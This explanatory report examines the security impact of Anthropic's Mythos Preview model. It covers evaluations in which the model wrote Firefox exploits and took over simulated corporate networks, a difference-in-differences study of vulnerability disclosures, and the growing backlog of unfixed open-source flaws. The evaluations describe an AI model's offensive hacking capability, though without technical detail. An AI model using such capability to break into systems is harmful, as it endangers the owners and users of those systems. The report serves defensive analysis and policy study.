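Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Mythos Preview would lead to a new era of hacking or was a fairly normal improvement with good publicity. Outsiders could check very little. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found 75 records in the public CVE catalogue that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited its researchers, and one named Project Glasswing, according to daily.dev (2026). These counts were weak evidence against the model, because finders often keep a flaw private for 90 days while the developer prepares a fix.

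There were also doubts about whether Mythos could do much that older or cheaper models could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence up to June. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

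Anthropic's best evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits came from a test on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five attempts at each of 50 known flaws. Mythos Preview took control of the program in 181 of its 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). But every attempt began with a crash that somebody had already found, and Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an intruder. Anthropic acknowledged that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Without them, Mythos Preview's success rate dropped from 72.4% to less than 5%.

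In *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. This objection has held up better than the others raised in April.

### Later tests

Mozilla published its results two weeks after the official announcement. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, compared with 22 from Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's own developers fixed the flaws, so the count is more than an unchecked claim by Anthropic. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from a better model, because a longer or more expensive search also finds more flaws.

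An elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen from the model, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model's advantage was speed and volume. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thought that the defects were "finite" and that defenders could eventually find them all. If he is right, at least about code that changes slowly, some of the extra work for security companies will be temporary.

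The British government's AI Security Institute tested how well Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview took it over in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version tested in May succeeded in six of ten attempts on this network, and in three of ten on a second network that no earlier model had taken over.

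These networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the software that companies buy to stop intruders. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, the question most relevant to CrowdStrike shareholders.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious published flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. By July the monthly total was around 2,500, about five times the record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Glasswing's usage credits probably paid for a lot of extra searching, which might have found many of the same flaws even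 with an older model.

### Mosk's comparison of companies with and without access

Better public models and higher spending could have raised the number of published flaws even without Mythos. To isolate Mythos's effect, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared companies that had the model with companies that Anthropic's rules barred from using it.

Mosk combined the CVE catalogue with American and Chinese government databases to build a record of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, which he assigned to the companies whose products they affected. The group with access has 13 members: Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since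 September 2025, so none could later join Glasswing. It barred Russian companies too, but few of them publish flaws as CVEs. Including nine Russian firms added only ten flaws, so the comparison is essentially with China.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose companies with access published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 80 afterwards, while companies without it went from 10 to 12. The second group grew by 20%, so the first would presumably have reached 36 without the model. The estimated effect is the difference between 80 and 36. Mosk's version for many companies and months is:

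log(1 + N) = α + δ + β(Glasswing × Post) + ε

N is the number of flaws in a company's products published that month. α is a constant for each company that accounts for its usual number of flaws, and δ is a constant for each month that accounts for anything that affected every company at once. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for a company that has access and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of access, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

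Between October 2025 and September 2026, access to the model was associated with an increase of about 120% in the number of flaws a firm published each month (β = 0.784, e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month, and the estimate corresponds to about 36 more.

The unadjusted average rose much further, from 29 to 116 a month, largely because of two companies. Microsoft published about 100 a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September, while Google went from 70 to 671. The 120% increase is closer to what a typical member saw because it was calculated using logarithms, which give the same percentage change equal weight at small and large companies.

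The result depends on the assumption that, without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk checked it in several ways.

| Comparison | β | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 0.784 | +119% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 | +119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own trend | 0.687 | +99% |
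| Chinese firms, allowing for access to Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The imaginary launch is a test of the method that should show no effect, and it shows almost none. The two groups' trends also did not differ by a statistically significant amount in the months before access. The first rise came in March, when launch partners were already using the model.

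Mosk found no sign that a change in Chinese policy had distorted the comparison. Companies in China must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and if the government had begun withholding more of them after April, Mythos would have looked better than it was. But published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by independent bodies, which don't need the company's cooperation, barely changed.

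The two lower estimates matter more. Chinese firms also lacked Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and allowing for that reduces the estimated effect of Mythos to about 63%. The increase is 40% relative to large non-Chinese firms, with weaker statistical support. Mosk had to end that comparison in May, while the effect was still growing, because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. "More than doubled" fairly describes the gap with Chinese firms, but part of that gap probably came from earlier Claude models.

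The number of flaws that could do the most damage increased about two and a half times, and the number that a program can't confirm automatically, such as a missing permission check, roughly doubled. The companies' own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month per company to finding 32, the most direct sign that they were using the model to find new ones.

### Repairs and attacks

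More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. To test this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when each fix appears. Relative to other companies, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also kept pace, taking a median of one day to pass on a fix. Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet.

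Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication, including flaws they were already using by then. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", because only 13 companies had access and exploitation is rare. The fall relative to Chinese firms was statistically significant over one month but not over three, and the reverse was true relative to large non-Chinese firms.

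The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall without a drop in attacks. Thirteen companies each publishing 29 flaws a month produce about 380 in total, and 1.4% of that is about five. If the total rises to 830 and attackers still use five, the share drops to about 0.6%. This seems to be roughly what happened, since Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws. The figures rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate rise or fall.

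Defenders would benefit more if Mythos were finding flaws that attackers were about to use. The number of zero-days would then fall, but so far it hasn't. Six months may be too short to see a change, because Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably developed most of the summer's zero-days before the launch.

### Outside researchers

Independent researchers find many flaws, and software makers pay them a reward, or bounty, for each valid report. If AI were displacing people who find flaws, it should have first displaced those who searched the Glasswing firms' code, because they were now competing with company teams that had a much better tool.

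Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. The chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change. The researchers stayed in the market but moved to code that the model had not yet reached.

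The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code found, on average, about one fewer flaw there every two years, a small change for any one person. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. But total external reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had found nothing in 2024.

Mosk's count of flaws did not measure income. Researchers may now earn less for each report or work longer to find one, and he notes that changes in bounty prices suggest lower returns. A testing company that charges by the day could also have plenty of work at a lower price.

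### The backlog

Finding flaws has gone much better than fixing them in open-source software, which small groups or volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself searches this code, pays outside security firms to check some of the results, and reports flaws privately to the maintainers. The table shows how far the findings had progressed on three dates.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
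|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 (6.9%) | 97 (0.4%) |
| September | over 26,000 | about 10% | under 1% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 (13.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

The May figures come from Help Net Security, and the September figures are Garrity's, as summarised in ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models. Between May and November, the list of possible flaws grew by about 15,000 and the list of fixed flaws by 532.

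Checking and fixing the flaws are both bottlenecks. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not apply to the roughly 31,000 they hadn't reviewed, because they probably didn't receive a random sample. Anthropic also says it has left many confirmed flaws unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as admitting that Mythos was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

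These figures cover different flaws from Mosk's, so they do not necessarily contradict his finding that repairs did not slow down. Mosk counts published flaws, mostly in the products of very large companies with their own security staff. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so unfixed flaws usually don't appear in his data. Anthropic starts with every possible flaw its models flag in open-source code, including false alarms. On its list, "disclosed" means reported privately to a maintainer, not published.

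The large companies may well have a backlog too. Anthropic said in May that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional published flaws a month across his 13 companies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers around 50 organisations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that these companies had found many flaws that were not yet published.

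### What this means for companies that sell security

When flaws are easier to find, there is more work at each later stage. Somebody has to check whether a suspected flaw is real and then decide how urgent it is, and the model is not yet reliable at judging urgency. Of 27 published flaws that Help Net Security examines, Mythos had rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers reviewed them. In one case, the model missed that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. This supports Tenable's argument that customers need more help ranking flaws when there are more of them.

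Customers then have to install the fixes, a stage Mosk could not observe. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that changes in how customers handle flaws have been uneven. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to large non-Chinese firms. Firewalls and endpoint products therefore have more to guard against until customers install the fixes, although recorded attacks have not clearly increased.

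Finding flaws looks less attractive as a stand-alone business. Palo Alto Networks told customers that the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. In July, Echo, which sells software supply-chain security, surveyed more than 80 senior American security managers. 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing software obtained from others was that they were finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to make more detection or scanning their next investment. Echo has a commercial interest in the answers, and the sample is small, but the results are consistent with the backlog of unfixed flaws.

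None of these studies measures security companies' sales. A customer with more flaws to handle could buy another product, hire staff, or use an AI company's tool to write the fixes.
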